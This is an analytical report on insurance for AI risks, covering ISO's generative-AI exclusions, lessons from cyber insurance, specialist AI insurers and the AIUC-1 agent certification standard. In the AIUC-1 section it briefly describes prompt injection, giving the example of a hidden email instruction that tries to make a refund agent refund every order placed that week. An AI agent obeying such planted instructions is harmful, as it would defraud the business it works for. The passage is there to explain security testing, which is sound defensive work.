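A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck, observing that insurers had known for years about government cyberattacks but had left the exclusion's wording unchanged. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, finding that the exclusion required a kind of military action that the attack on Merck did not involve. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's Supreme Court was to hear the case.

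Insurers began redrafting the war exclusion while the case was still in court. In late 2021, the Lloyd's Market Association published four model clauses for cyber policies, the broadest of which excluded all cyber operations by governments. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The rule took effect on March 31, 2023, and also required the exclusion to set out how the parties would decide which government was responsible.

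The Merck case shows one danger of relying on old wording for a new kind of loss. ISO's AI exclusions reduce that danger for insurers by naming the technology, but a court may one day have to apply ISO's 2025 definition of generative AI to systems its drafters did not foresee.

### What cyber insurers did for security

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which precautions worked, then charge lower premiums to companies that took them. People now have similar hopes for AI insurance.

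For *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance* (2018), Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, attended industry conferences, interviewed people who worked in cyber insurance, and analyzed the manuals and services that insurers gave their customers. The study found that, besides paying claims, insurers offered telephone hotlines, training materials and access to lawyers, investigators and public relations firms. They thus acted as "compliance managers" for companies that did not know how to respond to a breach.

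That is a real influence on conduct, but most of it concerns privacy law and what to do after an attack. Talesh's method can show what insurers offered and how they understood their work, but not whether their customers suffered fewer breaches than similar companies without insurance.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic. In their 2025 study, they consider whether AI insurers would face each of the obstacles that cyber insurers encountered. They conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but does little to improve their security. Their argument by comparison depends on how well they describe cyber insurance and how similar AI is.

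*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), co-written by Daniel Woods, drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After a cyberattack, the insurer usually supplies a lawyer to direct the investigation. The lawyer may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victims' lawyers could use it in court. So insurers can finish a claim without learning which precaution failed, and miss the information that officials in 2012 expected them to collect.

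Competition made the problem worse. Brokers and customers wanted quick applications, and an insurer that insisted on a technical inspection risked losing the sale to one that sent a questionnaire. The questionnaires covered whether a company used encryption, for example, but not whether it used it properly.

The best reply to this account concerns the period after 2019. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also began refusing to cover companies that lacked certain protections, above all multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard but gives no data. CSIS similarly says that insurers' requirements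 determined what corporate security looked like in practice.

There is some evidence that cyber insurance leads organizations to improve their security. In a 2022 survey by the security company Sophos, 97 percent of organizations with cyber insurance said they had improved their defenses to get better insurance terms. Sophos sells such defenses, and the respondents were describing their own behavior, but the figure is too high to dismiss.

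Governments, as well as insurers, demanded multi-factor authentication. New York's financial regulator began requiring it in 2018 for many of the companies it supervises, and a presidential order imposed it on federal agencies in 2021. The ransomware attacks also frightened companies into acting. Insurers probably sped up the spread of multi-factor authentication, especially among companies that no regulator supervised, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from the others.

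In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had told Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that it had done so only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The company had signed a form saying it met the requirement, but Travelers checked this only when it had a reason not to pay.

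All these effects came from insurers that covered cyber losses and could therefore set conditions. ISO's data exclusions influenced security only indirectly, by leading some companies to buy coverage from those insurers.

### How the AI exclusions differ

An AI exclusion can remove cover for mistakes a company made before the exclusion was added to its policy. The general liability policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, whenever the cause occurred. Suppose a contractor's chatbot undercounted the connectors for a canopy in 2025, when the contractor's policy did not mention AI. If the canopy falls on a shopper in 2027, the 2027 policy applies, along with any AI exclusion in it.

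Many companies with pollution losses, by contrast, could claim on old policies without the exclusion, because waste had often damaged land and water for years before anyone noticed. Most AI losses come to light sooner. A false advertisement, for example, causes harm when people read it. Insurers' silent exposure to AI losses from 2023 to 2025 should therefore shrink much faster than their pollution exposure did, unless courts allow new kinds of claim for old uses of AI.

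The market for insurance to replace excluded AI cover is more developed than the equivalent market for pollution was in 1986, but much less developed than the cyber insurance market was in 2014. Specialist insurers such as Armilla and CFC already sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses, but there is little sign so far of an affordable product for a roofer whose general liability policy excludes AI.

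Schwarcz and Wolff also note that most companies now buy cyber cover as a single policy, whereas AI can cause losses under almost any policy a business has. An insurer that covered only AI would have to understand falling canopies, defamation, bad advice and leaked records. Each kind of insurer may find it easier to add AI back to its own policies, as CFC has done, but then none would specialize in AI, and each would see only a fraction of the claims.

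Cyber insurers found an alternative to excluding everything. They feared that one attack on a widely used system, such as Microsoft Windows or Amazon's cloud service, could produce claims from many customers at once. They asked the government to share catastrophic losses, which it has not agreed to so far. They then limited how much cover they sold and excluded the worst events, including major attacks by governments, but kept paying for ordinary breaches.

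An AI exclusion written this way would apply only when a fault in a shared model harmed the customers of many policyholders at once. The roofer's insurer would still pay for one false advertisement, so it would have a reason to ask who checks the advertisements. Deciding when separate losses share a cause would be difficult. An insurer could easily show that one piece of software had infected thousands of computers, but would have more trouble showing that thousands of bad estimates came from the same flaw in a model.

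## Are the exclusions changing how companies use AI?

CSIS argues that the exclusions will cause large-scale changes in how companies use AI. It reasons that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, so they can't price the risk and exclude it instead, and businesses then avoid what they can't insure. In earlier cases, such as cars and workplace injuries, insurers eventually covered customers who met certain conditions. CSIS says most insurers have so far only excluded AI, and it describes this as regulating "by withdrawal" because customers are refused cover without being given a standard to meet.

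CSIS describes most of these changes as still to come. It accepts that current business policies generally cover AI, and it predicts that companies will adopt AI more slowly if insurers start using their exclusions at the next round of renewals.

Insurance would already be regulating AI only if insurers had attached exclusions to many policies, and if customers knew about them, could not buy replacement cover, and would rather give up AI than use it uninsured.

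### How many policies exclude AI?

The filing counts do not show how many policies contain an exclusion, but other evidence suggests that most did not by the autumn of 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and cited by CSIS, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The company sells AI insurance, so it benefits if silent cover looks dangerous. Even so, the figure implies that insurers had excluded very little of this risk. They may exclude more of it, since ISO confirmed the same month that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

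Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* says existing policies already cover most AI losses, with general liability the exception. It also says professional, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies have no AI exclusions. Berkley's form is a counterexample, but the claim may well be true of most policies in those lines.

CSIS's main evidence that insurers are retreating is the chart in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type have no cover. The chart comes from Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. They adapted it from a 2023 document by the broker Aon, so it reflects the market two years before ISO published its exclusions and can't show a retreat that began with them. The chart's lowest rating also includes risks that an insurer would cover if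 the customer arranged a special addition to the policy.

Insurance policies that don't mention AI don't always cover AI losses, particularly in London. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as a type of software, so the term "computer system" in its model cyber clauses includes AI, and the stricter clauses could exclude some AI losses. This may be one reason why, as Insurance Insider reports, insurers have filed AI exclusions largely in the United States and much less in Britain.

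### Do customers know about the exclusions?

The Geneva Association (Jia et al., 2025) surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in the United States, China, Britain, Japan, France and Germany. More than 60 percent of those at companies with over 50 employees believed that their insurance already covered generative AI risks. The survey reflects early 2025, when many of them were probably right, but any whose insurer has since added the CG 40 47 exclusion may now be wrong.

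Brokers doubt that their clients have noticed the exclusions. Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that most clients had not checked their cover. The article lists Testudo, which sells AI insurance, among its subjects, so the warning may be partly a sales pitch, but it matches what other brokers were saying in October.

An exclusion that nobody notices may be the worst outcome for safety. A roofer who still expects the insurer to pay for a chatbot's mistakes has no more reason than before to check what the chatbot says, and a competitor the chatbot defames can no longer count on the insurer to pay.

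### Is generative AI insurable?

If customers could easily buy the excluded cover elsewhere, the exclusions would matter much less. Whether insurers will sell it depends partly on whether they think they can insure AI at all. Many judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982:

- **Actuarial:** whether losses happen at random, how large the biggest loss could be, how large the average loss is, how often losses occur, and how much more the customer knows about the risk than the insurer does (information asymmetry).
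- **Market:** whether premiums can cover the losses and still be affordable, and whether customers find the limits high enough.
- **Societal:** whether the cover is consistent with public policy, and whether the law allows it.

CSIS relies on the Geneva Association's ratings to show that generative AI fails three of these criteria, but it lists the three inconsistently. One passage lists the maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, while another replaces loss frequency with the average loss. The second version is correct, because Jia and colleagues name the same three criteria and expect that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to study.

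Jia and colleagues call their ratings "inherently subjective" and offer them as a basis for discussion. They also rate generative AI as a whole, which makes small, ordinary uses look harder to insure than they are. On the average loss, for example, CSIS points out that AI losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's wrong information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But insurers would not normally cover those two losses under the same policy. The range would be far narrower for false advertisements by small contractors alone, and insurers have priced defamation by humans for decades.

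Similarly, the roofer's insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, plus legal costs, on any one advertisement. Correlated losses are a good reason for insurers to limit their total exposure to a particular model, but a weaker reason to refuse to pay for a single chatbot's error.

Information asymmetry is an obstacle even for small customers. The Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey supports CSIS on this point, since it found that insurers knew little about their customers' use of AI.

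The underwriters who answered it were only modestly worried, however. They supplied 94 percent of the responses, and the association published results for four of the 65 imaginary losses it had asked about. It scored each out of 25 by multiplying a rating for how plausible the loss was by a rating for its size:

| Imagined loss | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's client bad advice | 10.7 |
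| An AI malfunction shuts down a company's computers | 9.8 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 8.2 |
| A company recalls a harmful product that AI designed or made | 4.6 |

Only 18 percent of all responses rated customers' safety procedures as inadequate. The samples are small, with 19 responses on professional advice and apparently six on product recalls. The association also asked about exclusions but did not publish those answers because so much depends on a clause's exact wording.

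Jia and colleagues also find that older kinds of AI, which classify data or make predictions, fit Berliner's criteria fairly well. This finding gives some support to ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI, but it is harder to reconcile with Berkley's exclusion, which also applies to older AI such as spam filters.

### Will the market fill the gap?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two law professors, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from CSIS. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of existing policy already cover AI losses without mentioning AI, and that insurance that explicitly covers AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with a few small products and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone.

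Abraham and Sharkey want courts and insurers to consider AI liability one category at a time, so that a hard question about bodily injury, for example, need not affect the answer for defamation. Their approach is a good reply to CSIS's point about the enormous range of AI losses, because most of that range disappears once an insurer separates the categories.

Some evidence supports this account of the present. Gallagher cites a survey in which a fifth of respondents knew of insured companies with AI-related losses or claims. Just over half of the companies with losses were fully covered, 44 percent were partly covered and only 3 percent had no cover. The survey probably predates ISO's exclusions, because a Gallagher specialist commenting on it expected insurers to wait for more claims before introducing any.

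Their forecast is less certain. ISO's forms remove silent cover, so its existence today is weak evidence about 2028. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, which is less than a third of the current American cyber market. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product (one from an insurer licensed in the state) replaced the cover that the general liability exclusions remove.

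The views of CSIS and of Abraham and Sharkey could both prove right if many small firms go without cover for several years before an affordable product appears. Even a thriving market for that cover might not make AI use safer. Abraham and Schwarcz have argued that insurers rarely do much more than offset the carelessness that insurance creates.

### Pressure against broad exclusions

Brokers are pressing insurers to keep covering AI under ordinary policies. In October, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could cause confusion, and also told investors that there had been "very limited claim activity to date," Saini reports. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that AI would be impossible to separate from the other causes of many losses.

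The canopy collapse illustrates Studer's point. An exclusion forces the insurer and the contractor to argue about how much the AI's miscount, the estimator's approval and the crew's work each contributed to the collapse. As more companies use AI in routine work, they will have this argument over more claims.

Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in insurers offering plenty of coverage. Doyle's point about claims can support either side, because with few claims, insurers have little evidence to justify excluding AI but also little data for pricing the risk.

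Insurers have their own reasons to hesitate over excluding AI. Insurance Insider reports that AI can cause losses under so many kinds of policy that a single endorsement for all of them is nearly impossible to write. Some insurers are instead considering basing cover and price on how well a company manages its AI, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. If enough competitors do this, an insurer that excludes AI entirely will lose customers who have a broker to shop around for them. Small firms that accept whatever their renewal contains will benefit last.

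### What the AI supplier will pay

AI suppliers usually cap their liability at 12 months of fees, which limits what a company without insurance could recover from them. OpenAI's standard business terms include such a cap, according to CSIS, and other developers have comparable terms.

Suppose the contractor who built the canopy pays $3,000 a year for the estimating tool, and a court awards the injured shopper $400,000. With CG 40 47 attached to its policy, the contractor owes the money itself. Even if it proves the tool caused the mistake, a liability cap of 12 months' fees limits what it can recover from the supplier to $3,000. The contractor bears the other $397,000, or the shopper does if the contractor cannot pay.

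The cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so the shopper could sue the supplier directly. The outcome would be uncertain because, as Jia and colleagues note, American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an important exception for intellectual property claims. They promise to protect business customers against, for example, a suit alleging that the AI's output copies someone's work. This does little to fill the gap left by ISO's exclusions, because general liability policies covered few copyright claims even before the exclusions. The promises do not extend to bodily injury or defamation, the claims for which the exclusions matter most.

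Large companies have more bargaining power than a contractor, but CSIS says they too accept liability terms that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. Only a handful of developers sell the most advanced models, so a company that refuses their terms has to do without. This is a problem for CSIS's argument, because these companies use the AI even though they know the developer will pay for very little. However, they may be relying on silent cover, and might stop if their insurers excluded AI as well.

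### Would companies use AI uninsured?

AI developers themselves operate with far less insurance than they might need. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks while facing claims worth billions, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Neither company stopped selling AI. A lack of full insurance doesn't stop a company that has enough capital and expects enough profit.

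Firms with little to lose may carry on too, so the pressure should be strongest on companies with enough assets to be worth suing but not enough to survive a large judgment.

More than 90 percent of companies in the Geneva Association's survey said they valued cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for their insurance to get it. American respondents were especially willing, and more than a quarter would accept a 20 percent increase, according to Carrier Management (2025). Fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms would pay at least 10 percent more.

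Jia and colleagues caution that the willingness to pay is "surprisingly high," since survey respondents can say yes without paying. Insurance sellers have had a harder time since. Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that Neil Kessler, chief executive of the brokerage CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognize the risk but expects difficult conversations about their insurance budgets. If companies hesitate to buy AI cover, they are unlikely to stop using AI because they lack it.

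The survey also found companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure were the most interested in insurance. These companies would notice an exclusion most but may find it hardest to stop using AI.

### Has anyone stopped using AI?

CSIS forecasts slower AI adoption and supports this with comparisons to other industries. The clearest evidence for its view would be a company that had dropped, limited or hidden an AI tool and gave an exclusion as the reason. Neither the Geneva Association's survey nor the Lloyd's Market Association's identifies one. Both surveys took place in 2025, before insurers could use ISO's forms, so they could not have recorded reactions to those forms.

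A shortage of public examples would be weak evidence that the exclusions have no effect. A roofer who stops using a chatbot does not announce it, and a company that hides its AI use from its insurer will try to avoid publicity. Many customers have also had only one renewal since January 2026, and a company may not think about an exclusion until an insurer uses it to refuse a claim. But the shortage would count against the idea that the exclusions already work like a legal ban, because companies would complain publicly about a ban.

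Even if a company avoids AI, it might have reasons other than the exclusions. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the report by Jia and colleagues that some firms may stay away from high-risk generative AI even if they can insure it, because they want to see how their peers get on.

Hiding AI use is a particular concern because records of that use can help an insurer refuse a claim. A contractor could respond by keeping fewer records, or by officially banning chatbots while ignoring employees who use them on their own phones. Either would make mistakes harder to find, and the contractor would still not be covered if the AI's role came out in court.

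Figures on AI adoption don't show whether the exclusions are changing how companies use AI. Jia and colleagues cite McKinsey surveys in which the share of organizations using generative AI rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025, but that growth happened under silent cover. Lloyd's Market Association's *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* (2026) drew on 39 responses from firms in the Lloyd's market. These firms know exclusions well and were still adopting AI quickly, but they are insurers in London, and much of the 12 months came before ISO's forms were available.

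Exclusions could also be slowing AI adoption even as total adoption rises. Researchers could measure this by comparing companies whose policies renew at different times. A contractor whose policy renewed in January 2026 could have received CG 40 47 almost a year before a similar contractor whose policy renewed in December. If exclusions discourage AI use, the first contractor should have cut back, or started checking the AI's work, months earlier than the second. The comparison would require insurers' records of which policies include the form and data on how the customers use AI.

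## Do insurers set safety standards in return for AI cover?

A few specialist insurers sell the kind of AI cover that ISO's forms remove, and some of them want evidence of safety first. CSIS sees these products as early versions of the bargain insurers offered for older technologies, in which customers accepted conditions in exchange for cover. How much insurers ask of customers varies greatly between products.

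### Insuring a promise about accuracy

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a measure of how well an AI system works, such as its error rate, and on a threshold. Munich Re pays if the system fails to meet the threshold. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the customer as a company that has guaranteed its AI's performance to its own clients, with Munich Re backing the guarantee.

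Suppose a software company guarantees that its tool for screening mortgage applications will be right at least 95 percent of the time, and promises to pay banks $500 for each error beyond the permitted 5 percent. A bank runs 10,000 applications through the tool and finds 900 errors, 400 more than the guarantee permits. The company owes the bank $200,000, which Munich Re covers. Nobody has to sue or argue over whether the loss "arose out of" AI.

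The threshold is a kind of safety standard, because Munich Re has to evaluate a system before it can price the guarantee. CSIS reports that Munich Re has done this for a mortgage-screening tool. But the threshold applies to average accuracy. A load calculator that is right 99 percent of the time could meet it and still make an error that causes the roofer's roof to collapse on a tenant, and a performance guarantee is not designed to compensate the tenant.

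Munich Re also limits its exposure to correlated losses. It charges by volume, caps its payout on each guarantee and receives regular reports that can help it notice early if many customers' systems start failing together.

### Policies that pay for liability

Most of the other products are closer to ordinary liability insurance. The table draws on CSIS, Leung and colleagues, and AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage gap*.

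| Product | What it pays for | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla (April 2025) | Underperforming AI, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI, if the claim arrives while the policy is running | Meant for middle-sized and large companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, such as invented answers or leaked data | Up to $50 million per customer, tied to an audit |
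| AXA XL's cyber endorsement (October 2024) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |
| QBE's endorsement | Fines under the AI Act | The customer must show that it complies with the Act's governance rules |
| HSB's small-business policy (March 2026) | Injuries from AI-controlled equipment, property damage from AI-written instructions, advertising injury from AI content | Small and medium-sized businesses |
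| CFC (June 2026) | AI losses under seven of its existing kinds of policy | Within the terms of each policy |

AXA XL's endorsement does not help a company that uses a third-party service such as ChatGPT, although CSIS thinks those customers are the most likely to need cover. An insurer can examine the training data and testing of a company that runs its own model, but a roofing company with a chatbot subscription can show only how it uses the chatbot.

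HSB, owned by Munich Re, sells the closest product to the cover the roofer has lost. Its examples include water damage caused by a chatbot-written guide to installing an appliance, and an AI-made brochure that contains copyrighted material. Rosanes still knew of no admitted replacement in August, so HSB's policy may leave gaps, or HSB may not have licensed it widely.

QBE's condition that policyholders comply with the AI Act is the most direct link between insurance and regulation. But a company that complies fully should rarely be fined, so the cover would matter mostly when a company had the right procedures and a regulator still found a violation. Its value depends on whether the company must show compliance when it buys the policy or when it claims. If it must do so when it claims, QBE could cite the fine itself as a reason not to pay. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk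 systems until at least December 2027, so the condition currently requires less than it appears to.

Underwriters at Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI and make the answers a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that all insurers should do something similar instead of excluding AI. It recommends starting from existing guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Insurers then wouldn't have to invent a standard, but NIST's framework is voluntary and nobody certifies companies against it, so underwriters would mostly rely on the customer's word.

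It is difficult to judge how demanding these conditions are. Anyone can study the text of ISO's exclusions because insurers file them with state regulators, but several of the specialist products are surplus lines policies, and Leung and colleagues found that the contracts are generally not public.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The most detailed public conditions come from AIUC, the start-up where Trout works. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their AI agents certified. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes 51 requirements divided into 130 controls. Half the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and helps to develop the standard.

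The requirements fall into six groups:

- Data and privacy: the company must limit the data an agent can reach and prevent it from exposing one customer's information to another.
- Security: outside testers must attack the agent, for example with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
- Safety: the company must test for harmful output before release and send high-risk cases to a human.
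- Reliability: the company must guard against invented answers and unsafe use of connected software, and have a third party test both safeguards.
- Accountability: the company needs plans for AI failures, checks on its own suppliers, activity logs and a way to tell people they are dealing with AI.
- Society: the company must have guardrails against the use of its agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm.

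Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds. A tester might send it an email with a hidden instruction to refund every order placed that week. The security tests would check whether the agent obeys, and the accountability controls would require a log showing what it did.

### Who tests, and how often

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. AIUC then runs adversarial tests on the live system, and a separate auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

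Schellman was the first authorized auditor. The accounting firm Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba 2026). The standards company BSI audits operational controls. Sensiba says the auditor's job includes reviewing the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which goes well beyond the questionnaires cyber insurers have relied on.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, an auditor reviews all the controls each year, and AIUC can revise the standard quarterly as new kinds of attack appear.

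ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but Limebear doesn't give the pass rates. Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in 417 tests means the true failure rate on similar tests is probably below 0.7 percent, so an agent could still fail up to about 70 times in 10,000 such attacks.

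The certified companies mostly supply software and professional services. They include Fieldguide (2026), which has a platform for auditors, and BlackLine, which makes financial software. Bramwell (2026) reported BlackLine's certification in November, in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. KPMG describes its American firm as the first of the Big Four accountants with a certified AI capability. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, obtained certification for a voice agent it had built on ElevenLabs' platform.

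Other organizations have begun to recognize the standard. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) started letting companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification in October covering the business risks of AI systems.

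### What the certificate does for cover

AIUC requires the certificate for its insurance. ElevenLabs tells customers that certification lets them insure against losses caused by, for example, an agent giving someone incorrect information. When AIUC launched, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers track where AI goes wrong and can often make customers take particular steps to become certified.

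Neither Limebear nor Schellman explains what happens to the certificate or the insurance if an agent fails a quarterly test. If a failure suspended the cover or raised its price, the company would have a reason to keep the agent safe all year, but if it had no consequence until renewal, the company would mainly need to be ready for the annual audit. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

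Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a supplier decides which of its products, tools and data flows the certificate covers. A buyer may therefore see a certificate for a company whose other agents nobody has tested. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors that want repeat business may be reluctant to be strict. A supplier can pass some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

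AIUC both accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The AICPA's involvement may eventually add some outside authority, because it governs SOC 2, the audit report that business customers commonly request from software suppliers.

### Counting what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues, who work at AIFT, tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 threats, such as invented answers, deepfake fraud and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). They then listed 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently coded the insurer's position as affirmative, silent, excluded or not stated.

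| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a stated or silent position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None, or too little evidence | 969 | Not counted |

The researchers coded insurers' public claims, not contract terms. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website named it, even though the policy might attach conditions or a low limit. They call the 52.7 percent figure an upper bound and expect that a study of actual contracts would find much less affirmative cover.

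The study reads insurers' promises generously but probably understates the exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion accounts for 39 of the 91 excluded combinations, while ISO's three general liability forms together account for only three. The coders counted only threats that ISO's published wording captures directly, and the study acknowledges that a broad reading of "arising out of" would add many more.

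The percentages also don't measure market share. ISO's forms, which any American insurer can adopt, take up one column of 26, the same as a start-up's product. The 52.7 percent partly reflects the researchers' choice of 14 affirmative products and six exclusions.

The study is more useful as a guide to which threats insurers want to cover. Sellers of eight products claim to cover invented answers, and AIUC claims its product covers 44 of the 55 threats. No product expressly covers "shadow AI" (employees' use of AI tools without permission). None covers the combined losses that many insurers would suffer if one widely used model failed. The study identifies this as the only truly new insurability problem in its list.

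They also cite a companion paper that compared the products with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers claimed that seven products covered model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This could mean insurers are covering the wrong risks, although drift may be underreported because a model's gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

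### Could conditions become standard wording?

ISO has put safety conditions into standard forms before. Its protective safeguards endorsement for commercial property policies requires the customer to maintain listed equipment such as sprinklers and fire alarms. If the customer lets the sprinklers fail without telling the insurer, the insurer can refuse to pay for a fire. The condition works because sprinklers have a known effect on losses and an investigator can usually establish whether they were working.

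An AI version would need claims data. Armilla and AIUC have each insured AI for less than two policy years, and Munich Re does not publish its results for aiSure. Verisk could add a field to its claims records showing whether AI contributed to a loss, but it would have few such losses to record if insurers widely excluded them.

CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents at NIST, modeled on the system through which pilots report safety problems. The database would help show how often particular failures happen, but it would be less useful for setting prices, since a report of a chatbot's mistake does not show what an insurer would have paid for it.

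Insurers would also need an agreed test. AIUC-1 is the obvious candidate for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organization manages its AI, but not whether any particular system works. (It comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office.) AIUC may revise its standard four times a year, while the Insurance Services Office would have to file any change in its wording with state regulators. A form could avoid this by referring to the latest version of an outside standard, but regulators might object to approving a form whose meaning can change every quarter. By adopting AIUC-1, the Insurance Services Office would also let a company that sells AI insurance decide who qualifies for cover.

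The third need is a compliance check that a small firm can afford. The roofer will not commission a four-week audit of its chatbot. A standard form could instead restore cover if the tool's supplier held a current certificate, so the roofer would only have to choose a listed product. Electrical goods provide a precedent. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electricity, and it went on to certify products. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a stake in the comparison.

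A certificate for the tool would not show whether the roofer used it sensibly, so the insurer could also require human review of AI-written advertisements, which a dated email would be enough to prove. A contractor's notes on its AI use can count against it under CG 40 47, but under such a clause they would help it get paid.

The contractor whose estimating tool miscounted the connectors for the canopy had a person approve the figure. That would satisfy a condition requiring review, so the insurer would have to pay when the canopy fell. The insurer might then ask for something more specific, such as a second calculation for anything that bears weight. Insurers usually develop good conditions this way, by paying for losses that the old conditions failed to prevent.

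The Lloyd's Market Association could publish a conditional clause more quickly than ISO because it needs no state approval. But if the clause were optional, competition could discourage insurers from using either body's wording, as it discouraged technical inspections in cyber insurance.

Coverage B and small firms would be the easiest place for ISO to start, because losses there are modest, human review is cheap, and insurers already know what defamation claims cost. But the AI agendas Verisk has announced concern other kinds of insurance.

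### Safer companies, or only careful buyers?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurance already improves AI suppliers' conduct. Small suppliers need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and to get it they have to adopt the safeguards insurers require. This is plausible and fits the contracts that Armilla has reviewed, but the same pattern would appear if insurers attracted suppliers that were already careful.

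Suppose 50 careful suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious loss each year, and 50 careless suppliers each have a 3 percent chance. Together they can expect two serious losses a year. If only the careful suppliers get certified, the insurer will see a loss rate of 1 percent among certified suppliers and 3 percent among the rest, even though certification has prevented no losses. If the wish for a certificate instead makes 20 of the careless suppliers careful, expected losses fall to 1.6 a year, but the insurer still sees the same two rates. Low losses among certified companies therefore cannot, on their own, show that the conditions work.

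The reported speed of some certifications suggests that certification often selects agents that were already close to meeting the standard. Immobiliare.it got its certificate in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. Customers who build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. But if ElevenLabs added safeguards to its platform to pass, certification may have improved many customers' agents at once with little work on their part.

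Selection still helps an insurer by keeping down the cost of claims and allowing lower premiums. It matters because those who most want insurance may be the riskiest, which is one explanation for the poor record of the insured factories in Shenzhen.

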